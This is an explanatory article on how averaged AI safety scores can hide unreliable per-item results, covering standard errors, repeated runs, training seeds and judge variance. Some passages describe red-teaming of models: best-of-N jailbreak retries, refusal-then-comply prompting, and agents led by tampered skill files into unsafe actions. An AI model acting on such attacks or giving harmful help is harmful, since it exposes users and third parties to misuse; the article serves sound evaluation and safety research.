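# When average safety scores hide unreliable results on individual cases

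## What an average says and what it leaves out

Developers and outside researchers test language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text, for safety before and after release. They may want to know how often a model helps with dangerous requests, or whether a new training method makes it more honest. In most of these tests, researchers run the model on a set of inputs, score each result and report the average. People then use the average in abstracts, comparison tables and release decisions, often without the individual scores. Two methods with the same average can have very different effects on individual inputs. One may help a little on every input, while the other helps on most and makes results worse on the rest.

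### How researchers make a safety score

An evaluation is made up of items, which are single test cases such as a prompt, a question or a scenario. The model produces an output for each item, and that output has to be turned into a number. For a multiple-choice question, a program can check which option the model picked. For free text, researchers usually rely on a judge, which is a second model or a classifier that labels the output, for example as harmful or harmless. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) used two judge models from companies other than the tested model's maker, and counted a request as answered only when both judges labelled it so. In a human check of 100 responses, the human labels matched the judges' labels in 91.0% of the cases where the two judges agreed, so the labels contain some error before anyone averages them.

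The last step produces the aggregate score, one number computed over many items, samples or training runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model, gives a typical example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured the share of prompts for which the response did not assist the harm. Without standing instructions from an operator, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%), compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

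Most of the gap between those two figures comes from a single area, illegal substances. There the model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted as a failure even when the response discouraged drug use. Anthropic explains this beneath its table, but a reader who saw only the two averages could not tell it from a small decline in all 16 areas.

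### Spread and standard error

The ± in such a table is easy to misread, because two different quantities can stand behind it. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, separates them with an example from medicine. Suppose that researchers measure fasting blood sugar in 36 people and find a mean of 106 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 30. The standard deviation describes the spread between people: if the values follow a bell curve, about 95% of individuals lie within two standard deviations of the mean, from 46 to 166. The standard error describes how far the calculated mean is likely to fall from the true mean of the population. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size,

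SE = SD / √n,

which here gives 30/6 = 5 mg/dL. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the true mean lies between 96 and 116.

With 3,600 people instead of 36, the standard error would fall to 0.5. The spread would stay at about 30, because measuring more people doesn't make them more alike. A doctor who mistook the narrow interval around the mean for the range of her patients' blood sugar would be badly wrong about most of them.

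The same formula works for evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions the testers might have asked. The standard error then measures how much the average would move with another draw. Questions that come in related groups, such as one question in several languages, need a clustered version of the formula. Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. This is good practice, but the standard error measures only the precision of the mean. Anthropic's ± 0.73% must also measure precision, because if a response counts as either harmless or harmful and 94.67% are harmless, the standard deviation between single responses is about 22 percentage points.

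Readers confuse the precision of an average with the variation in individual outcomes, even when the figures are correct. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) reports two experiments comparing people who saw confidence intervals, which show how precisely a mean is estimated, with people who saw the wider intervals that show how much individual outcomes vary. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues later ran three preregistered randomized experiments and concluded that experts make the same mistake.

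### One mean, three interventions

A small invented example shows what can hide behind a precise mean. Call any change that researchers want to test an intervention: a new instruction, a training method, an edit to the model's internal computations. Its effect on an item is the score with the intervention minus the score without it. Suppose that an intervention raises the score by 1.0 on 70% of items and lowers it by 1.0 on the other 30%. The mean effect is

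0.7 × (+1.0) + 0.3 × (−1.0) = +0.4.

A second intervention raises the score by 0.4 on every item, so its mean effect is also +0.4. A third does nothing on 84% of items and adds 2.5 on the rest, so its mean effect is +0.4 too.

| Intervention | Effect on items | Mean effect | Standard deviation | Standard error, 1,000 items | Items made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | +1.0 on 70%, −1.0 on 30% | +0.4 | 0.92 | 0.029 | 30% |
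| Uniform | +0.4 on all | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Concentrated | +2.5 on 16%, 0 on 84% | +0.4 | 0.92 | 0.029 | none |

With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval for the mixed intervention's average effect is roughly 0.34 to 0.46, a clear positive result by any usual standard. Testing 100,000 items would make the interval ten times narrower, but three items in ten would still get worse.

As Habibzadeh points out, a reader who knows the number of items can calculate the standard deviation from the standard error. The standard deviation distinguishes the mixed intervention from the uniform one, but not from the concentrated one, which has the same mean, standard deviation and standard error as the mixed one and harms nobody. Telling those two apart requires looking at the effects item by item, or at least counting how many fall below zero.

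### Heterogeneity and noise

Counting the negative effects brings in a new difficulty, because measured effects also vary by chance. Miller writes the score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is the average score that the model would get if it answered that question again and again, and ε_i is the luck of one particular answer. Heterogeneity means real differences between items, in their x_i or in the effect that an intervention has on them. Noise is the part that comes from ε_i.

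If each measurement under the uniform intervention includes a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.92, the measured effects look much like those of the mixed intervention. About a third of the items appear to get worse, although every one truly improves by 0.4. Repeating the experiment distinguishes the two cases. Under the mixed intervention, measured without error, the same 30% of items are negative the second time. Under the uniform intervention, a new random third is negative, so only about one item in nine is negative both times.

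Medical researchers know this problem well. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* describes a simulated trial of 30 patients in which the drug group and the placebo group differ by 2 points on a depression scale. Ranking the patients in the drug group by how much they improved, and labeling them "responders" and "non-responders", is not by itself evidence that the drug suits some patients better than others, because outcomes in the placebo group vary too and the two groups overlap.

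A per-item rate is the probability that the model fails (or succeeds) on a given item over repeated runs. Very different sets of per-item rates can produce the same average. For example, a harmless rate of 94.67% means that about one response in nineteen is harmful. At one extreme, one prompt in nineteen draws a harmful response every time and the rest never do. At the other, every prompt draws a harmful response about once in nineteen tries. Testers who run each prompt once should expect the same average and the same standard error in both cases. The difference matters when someone can repeat a request, because repetition never produces a harmful response on eighteen of the nineteen prompts in the first case but eventually does on all of them in the second.

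### Running the same input twice

In medicine, a treatment's effect on an individual usually can't be measured. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* defines the average treatment effect as the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the usual trial gives the treatment to one random group, withholds it from another and compares the group averages. This yields an estimate for the average person in the trial (Kravitz and Duan, 2022, *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice*).

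Doctors can learn more about how an individual responds by giving each patient every treatment in turn, more than once. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, each patient takes all four first-line blood-pressure drugs, then repeats two of them. Without the repeats, the investigators could not tell whether a patient did better on one drug because of the drug itself, the season or ordinary day-to-day variation. Such designs are rare. *Response heterogeneity*, a discussion of personalised medicine in psychiatry and chronic pain, explains that they can be prohibitively long and expensive, are sometimes unethical, and assume that the effects of one treatment have worn off completely before the next begins.

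Testing a language model avoids most of these obstacles. A researcher can easily run the same input with and without the intervention, and nothing carries over between runs if each starts as a fresh conversation. Subtracting one score from the other gives the effect on that item. Miller recommends this pairing when two models answer the same questions, because it cancels out the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both models and so shrinks the error bar on the mean difference. In one of Miller's worked cases, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third. More importantly here, pairing gives a separate effect for each item, which comparing two averages cannot do.

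The method requires the same model on both sides of the comparison. Jordan notes that eight of the nine commercial models in the study had no fixed version, so a later rerun would measure whatever the provider was then offering. Pairing is even harder when the intervention is training a model, since the trained and untrained versions may differ because of randomness in training as well as the training method.

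One run on each side is enough when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token (a word or part of one), because the researcher can read off the probability the model gives each option. Miller points out that the random part ε_i then vanishes, so the difference between the two probabilities is the effect on that item, with no sampling error.

Most safety tests involve longer outputs that the model samples at random, so an intervention's effect on an item is a difference between two probabilities that can't be observed directly. Suppose a model answers a certain request 20% of the time without the intervention and 50% of the time with it, a true effect of +30 points. A single run on each side can only give a difference of −1, 0 or +1, and one time in ten it will give −1, which wrongly suggests that the intervention made the model less likely to answer. Ten runs on each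 side give an estimate with a standard error of about 20 points, which is still large next to an effect of 30. Reducing it to 5 points takes around 160 runs on each side for this one item.

In Jordan's experiment, ten runs per question were enough to show that the effect differs between questions, but too few to measure it precisely on any one of them. The experiment put 60 opinion questions to each model in two ways, directly and after the model had refused a larger version of the same request, with ten runs of each question each way. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after the refusal, a mean effect of +36.5 points with a 95% interval from 28.2 to 45.0. With 60 questions, an interval that wide implies that the measured effects on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 33 points. Chance variation over ten runs could produce a standard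 deviation of at most about 21 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so chance explains at most about two fifths of the variance, and the rest comes from real differences between questions. Jordan's own analysis also attributes most of the variance to these differences.

Three areas of safety research supply well-studied cases of the problem. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to push its behaviour one way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a positive average effect even though about a third of the samples moved the wrong way. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the performance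 gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels that this training closes. A best-of-N attack tries a harmful request up to N times and counts it as broken if any attempt succeeds. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests broken, therefore depends on how success rates are distributed across requests as well as on their average.

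## Choosing the summary that the decision needs

People run safety tests to decide which of two models to release, whether to let a model act without supervision, or whether to adopt a new training method. Different decisions depend on different features of the per-item rates, so whoever runs the test should name the decision before choosing a summary.

### Two models that fail 1% of the time

Suppose Model A fails on 1% of its responses to every prompt, while Model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Testers who send each model 10,000 prompts, once each, should expect about 100 failures from either one. Both measured failure rates would be about 1%, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the testers couldn't tell the models apart from these data.

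A second pass over the same prompts distinguishes the two models. Model B fails on the same 100 prompts again. Model A also fails about 100 times, but only about one of those failures is on a prompt that failed before. After 100 passes, Model A has failed at least once on about 63% of the prompts (1 − 0.99^100 = 0.634), while Model B has still failed on only 1%.

The two models also need different fixes. Model B's developers can collect the bad prompts, look for what they have in common, and retrain the model or block similar requests. This works well if the bad prompts share a recognisable feature, but otherwise the fix covers only the prompts that testers happened to try. Model A has no bad prompts to find, so its developers have to lower the failure rate everywhere or check every response before anyone acts on it.

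In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. They write that you can't tell from an accuracy figure whether an agent fails only on particular tasks or at random across all of them. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one with 165 general assistant tasks and one with 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the paper's overall reliability score improved only a little.

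That score includes outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is informative for agents that succeed only some of the time on many tasks, but rare failures barely lower it. Model A would score 0.96 and Model B 1.00, a small gap given how differently the two models behave after 100 tries.

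### The case for the average

For many decisions the two models are equally bad, and the average is the right summary. Suppose 1,000 people each ask one question 100 times. Either model fails on about 1,000 of the 100,000 queries. If each failure costs roughly the same to fix, an operator who pays for all of them has no reason to care how the failures are spread across people.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, writes this as

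expected failures = Q × p,

where Q is the number of queries and p the average failure rate. Broadwater presents the formula as an approximation that assumes independent responses. The expected number doesn't actually need that assumption. Only the variation around it does.

The formula requires the test to resemble real use, both in its mix of prompts and in the system it tests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that benchmarks often fail the second requirement, because they query a model through a single channel that ordinary users generally don't use. An average from such a test may be precise and still predict the wrong number of incidents.

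The count also depends on what the testers call a failure. Broadwater ran 90 safety prompts 100 times each on two open-weight models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B, and calculated the expected incidents per 100,000 queries. Counting only harmful responses gave 5,361 for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS, a ratio of about four to one. Counting every failure to refuse raised the figures to 19,504 and 1,715, more than eleven to one. Counting gibberish as well raised GPT-OSS to 7,821, and the ratio fell to two and a half to one. GPT-OSS comes out ahead under all three definitions, but its margin varies enough to matter to an operator deciding whether switching models is worthwhile.

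Averages also take relatively little testing to estimate. With 10,000 prompts run once each, testers can estimate a 1% failure rate to within about 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, however the failures are spread across prompts. Estimating the rate for a single prompt that precisely would take about 10,000 runs of that prompt. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), an overview of methods for testing systems that generate text, notes that researchers can compute average performance from a representative sample, but to assess worst-case behaviour they have to look for problems everywhere, including in cases that are hard to predict.

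Quantiles and maxima are noisier than averages and easier to cherry-pick. The 99th percentile of 1,000 scores depends on about ten items. The worst score can only stay the same or get worse as testers add items, so more thorough testing tends to make a model look worse. Counting whether any of k attempts succeeds leaves even more room for choice. Brooker (2026) gives the example of a twenty-sided die that "succeeds" when it lands on one chosen face. The chance of at least one success is 5% with one throw, 72% with 25 and 99.4% with 100. Allowing enough tries could make a weak attack on a model look strong in the same way. Averages leave fewer such choices, although the selection of prompts can still bias them.

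A single number also lets people rank models and make yes-or-no decisions. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system one top-level grade so that nontechnical users can decide things such as whether to buy it. It also gives a grade for each hazard to help readers concerned about a particular danger, which seems a sensible compromise.

Judging models by their worst case has drawbacks too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations built on very conservative choices risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. If testers can find at least one failure in every model by searching hard enough, a rule that allows no failures rejects every model and doesn't help anyone choose between them.

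### When failures don't simply add up

The argument for the average assumes that no single failure matters much and that developers have time to notice and correct a problem before the losses pile up. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers often can't assume this. If a few failures account for most of the possible loss, the average describes the wrong part of the distribution. Navaie proposes requiring more evidence for a safety claim when the possible failure is more severe or harder to reverse. In commercial aviation, the design target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy, because AI developers lack the historical failure data to make such a target meaningful.

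Navaie also checked ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. This pilot is weak evidence of how common the practice is across the field, because Navaie alone coded the papers and the 95% interval for the proportion runs from 17% to 69%.

The problem is more serious with agents, because they can delete files or move money. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes their failures as commonly heavy-tailed in severity, with most of them benign and some catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracts the result from 1. They give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so wiping a company's database can count for at most four times as much as a low-severity violation. An agent that commits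 a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity one on 1% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare catastrophes. They report the violation rate and the severity separately, and those two figures distinguish the agents in this example.

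A better summary can't make up for missing data, though. If 3,000 independent tests find no failures, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that below some failure rate no benchmark of feasible size can certify a system, and that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence. It also argues that dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless is an overcorrection, since adversarial testing has found real vulnerabilities and led to improvements.

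### When someone can try again

Ordinary users run into failures by chance, so they mainly need to know how common failures are, but an attacker goes looking for them. Suppose Model A fails on 1% of tries for every harmful request, while Model B always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request and can repeat it without limit will succeed against Model A after 100 tries on average, but will never succeed against Model B on 99% of requests. An attacker who would accept any harmful output can send varied prompts and will need about 100 on average against either model. Testers therefore have to decide what the attacker wants, how many tries the attacker can make, and whether a reworded request counts as the same prompt. If rewording can turn a safe prompt into a bad one, Model B is less secure than it looks.

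In Broadwater's experiment, four models first answered the 90 prompts three times each, a typical depth for a benchmark, and got average safety scores between about 0.77 and 0.99. With 100 runs per prompt, every model had a smaller share of prompts with no failures than with three runs. Part of that drop is expected, because extra runs can add failures to a prompt's record but can't remove any. The size of the drop is more informative because it depends on how the failures are spread across prompts.

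Broadwater also reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That range is useful for estimating an average, but it isn't enough to conclude that a model handles a particular prompt safely. A prompt with Model A's 1% failure rate will produce no failures in 50 runs about 60% of the time.

Repetition can make success less likely when a user needs every attempt to work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds with the chance that all k do, and recommends choosing between them according to what the product needs. In its example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This holds if the agent succeeds 75% of the time on the task in question. An agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest also averages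 75%, but its average chance of three successes in a row is 75%. Anthropic notes that success rates differ between tasks, so the average alone isn't enough to calculate the chance that all k attempts succeed.

### When one person bears all the failures

The example of the 1,000 people with recurring questions also shows where Model B is the worse choice. With Model A, about 630 of them see at least one failure over their 100 queries, and very few see more than four. With Model B, the same total number of failures falls on only ten people, who never get a good answer, while the other 990 never see a failure. If those ten share a language or a medical condition, the operator has a fairness problem that can't be seen from the 1% failure rate. The operator needs to know the failure rate of the worst-served group.

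A similar problem arises when someone presents a method as a dependable way to control a model. An operator who adds a steering vector to stop a model from giving dangerous advice relies on it for every response, and may have removed other safeguards because of it. A positive mean effect doesn't justify that reliance, because the method may push some responses the wrong way, as Braun and colleagues' steering vectors did. The operator needs to know the share of items that the method makes worse.

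How much this unreliability matters depends on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. When a person reviews each result, a failure mostly takes up reviewing time, which adds up across tasks and is measured well by an average. Without a reviewer, the same error goes directly into someone's bank account or medical record.

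### Matching the summary to the decision

Several of these summaries require testers to choose the number of tries, the size of the tail, or the groups to compare. Brooker's die shows why they should make these choices before they see the results. They can also report the mean alongside these summaries without running more tests. The tail mean in the table, also called conditional value at risk, is the average score over the worst few percent of cases.

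| Decision | Matching summary | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast total incidents in wide use, or rank models by them | Mean failure rate | Many prompts that resemble real use, one run each |
| Rely on a method as dependable control | Share of items made worse | Every item with and without the method, with repeated runs if outputs are random |
| Release a model to people who can retry | Share of prompts that ever fail in N tries | Many runs per prompt, with N set to what an attacker can afford |
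| Allow actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm | Tail mean of severity | Severity scores, not just pass or fail, and enough items or targeted searching to reach the bad cases |
| Serve people who each bring one kind of input | Failure rate of the worst group | Group labels chosen in advance and enough items in every group |

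## Separating variation across items, samples, seeds and judges

Most of the summaries in that table need some kind of repetition, and testers can repeat a safety test in several ways. They can add new items, reword existing ones, sample more answers from the model, have the judge score the same answers again, add another judge, or retrain the model with a new seed (the number that fixes the randomness of a training run). Each kind of repetition measures a different source of variation, so an error bar covers only the sources that the testers varied. Fifty answers to one prompt show how much the model's answers to that prompt vary, but not how it would answer other prompts. Testing one trained model on ten thousand prompts doesn't show how the model would have turned out with another seed.

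### Variance between items and within items

Miller's split of a score into x_i, the model's average on item i, and ε_i, the luck of one answer, also splits the variance. By the law of total variance,

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ_i²],

where Var(x) is the variance between the items' averages and E[σ_i²] is the typical variance among answers to the same item. If testers draw n items and sample K answers to each, the variance of the overall mean is

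Var(mean) = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/K) / n.

Adding items shrinks both parts of the variance of the mean, while adding answers per item shrinks only the second. Miller gives an example in which each answer scores 0 or 1 and the items' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ_i²] is 1/6. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance of the mean by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

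Ignoring the split can make an error bar far too small. Suppose testers sample 50 answers to each of 100 prompts, and half the prompts fail every time while the other half never fail. The failure rate is 50%. Someone who treats the 5,000 answers as independent gets a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000) = 0.7 percentage points.

But after the first answer to each prompt, the other 49 added nothing. The test has only 100 independent observations, so the correct standard error is

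√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 5 percentage points.

The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 40% to 60%, whereas the naive calculation gives 48.6% to 51.4%.

If every prompt failed half the time instead, Var(x) would be zero and 0.7 points would be the correct standard error. Testers can average the 50 answers to each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages, without knowing in advance which case applies. This gives about 5 points in the first case and about 0.7 in the second.

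The 5-point figure accounts for the variation from drawing a different set of prompts. There is no uncertainty about the score on these particular 100 prompts, because each one always gives the same result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, treats accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on the wider population as separate quantities. A safety claim usually concerns the wider population, since users and attackers write their own prompts.

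Some testers try to remove variation between repeated answers to the same item by setting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. Miller advises against this. At temperature zero, a model answering true-or-false questions always gives the answer it favours, so every success rate becomes 0 or 1. If the rates ranged evenly from 0 to 1 before, the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Questions that the model gets right about half the time then look like ones it always or never gets right. The average success rate can also shift, and in another of Miller's examples it rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

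### Clustered standard errors

Repeated answers to one prompt form a cluster, which is a group of observations that tend to come out alike. Questions about the same passage of text also form a cluster, and so do translations of one question. Miller's clustered standard error starts from the ordinary formula and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄).

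Here s_{i,c} is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall mean. When two scores in a cluster fall on the same side of the mean, the product of their deviations from it is positive, which increases the standard error. When the scores in a cluster are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

Accounting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error, as Miller found for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points. The clustered one was 1.34, about what 1,000 unrelated questions would give. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.51. A safety test that puts each harmful request to the model in several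 languages or phrasings has the same structure as MGSM.

Survey statisticians have a shortcut for judging how much clustering matters, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of models' cultural values, apply to language models. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. In the example with 100 prompts, ρ is 1 and m is 50, so the variance is 50 times the naive figure and the standard error about seven times. Didenko and colleagues also pass on a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters to be reliable. With only 11 to 20, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8 to 12% of the time.

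### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

Miller calculates that pairing two models' scores lowers the variance of their difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n. The covariance is largest when scores vary widely across prompts and both models tend to score high or low on the same ones. Suppose developers change the model in the example, and the new version now passes six of the 50 bad prompts and fails no new ones. The failure rate falls from 50% to 44%. If the developers treat the two results as independent, each has a standard error of 5 points and the difference has a standard error of about 7, so the 6-point improvement looks like noise.

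The paired differences are −1 on six prompts and 0 on the other 94. Their mean has a standard error of 2.4 points, and the 95% interval for the improvement is about 1 to 11 points.

That interval applies only to these two versions of the model. If the change was a new training method, training again with another seed might produce a version that fixes a different set of prompts, and testing more prompts can't show how different that set would be.

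### What changes when the training seed changes

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this for safety scores in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned (further trained) two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with safety-related questions left out. They trained each pairing of model and dataset with five seeds, making five passes over the data each time. After each pass, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and counted the share it fulfilled.

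Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in every case, by an amount that depended on the seed. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. This is the largest gap that Fraser and colleagues report, so it overstates the typical effect of the seed, and luck in the sampled answers probably contributed to it. Sampling alone would not usually produce a gap this wide, though. Over 440 prompts it would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five tests of a single model would usually span less than 5. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the results for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model might have concluded otherwise.

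Seeds had a much larger effect in an experiment on image classifiers. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image below a given size would alter the network's answer. They measured certified robustness as the share of 100 test images for which the proof succeeded within five minutes. At one size of change, certified robustness averaged 54.3% across the ten networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The largest gap between the best and worst seeds was 83 points.

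The networks' accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached 99.4%. They gave all ten networks the same images, so the choice of images can't explain the gap in robustness. Still, this result comes from one tiny architecture, at the size of change where the spread was widest. On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with and without frost, the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points. Even that is large compared with published improvements. In 11 papers that Le and Cao surveyed, the best improvements in certified robustness ranged from 2 to about 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

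Le and Cao object to training ten networks and keeping the best, even if a developer will only ever use one, because this amounts to tuning the seed on the test set. To check whether seeds that do well on some images also do well on others, they split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. For digits the correlation was at least 0.97, so picking the best seed would have worked, but for the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31. A developer who has chosen a network this way should therefore test it again on new items. Someone claiming that a training method improves robustness has to report results for several seeds, because other people who use the method will get different seeds.

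The seed can also change which method scores best. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's activations into simpler features that researchers hope to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. The same variant scored best with all three seeds on only nine metrics. On sixteen, two different variants came first, and on the other nine, the best variant was different for each seed.

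Chance alone would produce many of these disagreements. If the four variants were equally good, a metric would pick three different winners with a probability of about 0.38, so Chanin doesn't treat the last group of nine as evidence in itself. Only about two of the 34 metrics would pick the same winner all three times by chance (a probability of 1 in 16 for each), so the nine consistent metrics probably do measure real differences. Several of them are closely related measures of reconstruction error, though, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent metrics would be.

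Chanin's breakdown of the variance is more informative than the count of winners. For one metric, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, the choice of variant explained 5% of the variance in scores, the training seed explained 71%, and the point in training at which Chanin took the score explained the rest. Chanin deliberately chose four similar variants, and the metrics gave more similar rankings when the designs differed more.

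### A stable total with changing items

Some scores barely change when testers repeat the whole experiment. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use "skills", reusable packages of instructions and files. In each case, an attacker has tampered with the files, and a script checks afterwards whether the agent did the unsafe thing the attacker wanted. For one combination, the Codex agent running GPT-5.4, they ran the same 60 cases three times, ten from each of six risk domains. The table shows the number of successful attacks.

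| Run | Context trust | Agency scope | Execution | Data boundary | Memory and audit | Supply chain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 25 |
| First repeat | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| Second repeat | 8 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 29 |

The attack success rate averaged 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that their aggregate results for this configuration are reasonably robust to the agent's randomness, which seems right for the overall rate.

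However, the original run and the first repeat did not have the same 25 successful attacks. Successes rose by two in context trust and four in data boundary, and fell by one in execution, two in memory and three in supply chain. So at least six cases went from safe to unsafe and at least six went the other way, together a fifth of the test. The true number could be higher, because changes within a domain can cancel out.

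The total number of successes over 60 cases is fairly stable from run to run, even when individual outcomes are not. If case i succeeds with probability p_i, the variance of the total is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i). At an average success rate of 44%, the standard deviation of the rate is therefore at most 6.4 points. It reaches that maximum when every case has a 44% chance of success, and about 30 of the 60 cases then change outcome between two runs. As with Models A and B, testers need each case's outcome in each run to know how many cases change.

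In the same paper, successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 when the agent was given written safety instructions as a defence. The number of successful attacks had a standard deviation of about 2.3 across three identical runs, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.3. The drop of seven is about twice that. The defence probably helps, but one run with the instructions and one without is thin evidence, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

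### Variation that comes from the judge

Jin and colleagues' scripts avoid a source of variation that most safety tests have. When a model scores free text, the result depends on which model does the scoring, and Messing shows what follows for the error bar. His approach borrows from generalizability theory, a method that educational testers use to separate differences between pupils from differences between examiners. Leaving out the smaller terms, the variance of the mean is

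σ²_item/N + σ²_judge/M + σ²_item×judge/(N·M) + σ²_repeat/(N·M·R),

with N items, M judges and R repeated calls. The σ²_judge term represents some judges being stricter than others overall, and σ²_item×judge represents judges disagreeing about particular items.

The number of items doesn't appear in the judge term, so testing more items can't reduce it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. In Messing's simulations, as the number of items grows, the usual 95% interval, which ignores the judge term, narrows around a value that depends on the judge and contains the true value less and less often.

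Messing measured these terms on safety responses from AILuminate, using 36 prompts, four models and three judges. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean, and their disagreement about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items within a hazard category made up 20.8%, and the wording of the judge's instructions by itself made up less than 0.5%. The sample is small, and since 94% of responses were safe, most of the variance came from a few borderline cases. Messing also treated each response as a fixed item, so these figures don't include how much the tested models' answers would vary if sampled again.

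Other tests also find large differences between judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores from three judges varied two to four times as much as scores from one judge run ten times. A single judge can also be inconsistent, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to a judge scoring the same question differently on different calls. Averaging many calls reduces that noise but leaves any bias in place, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes in a study of essay scoring.

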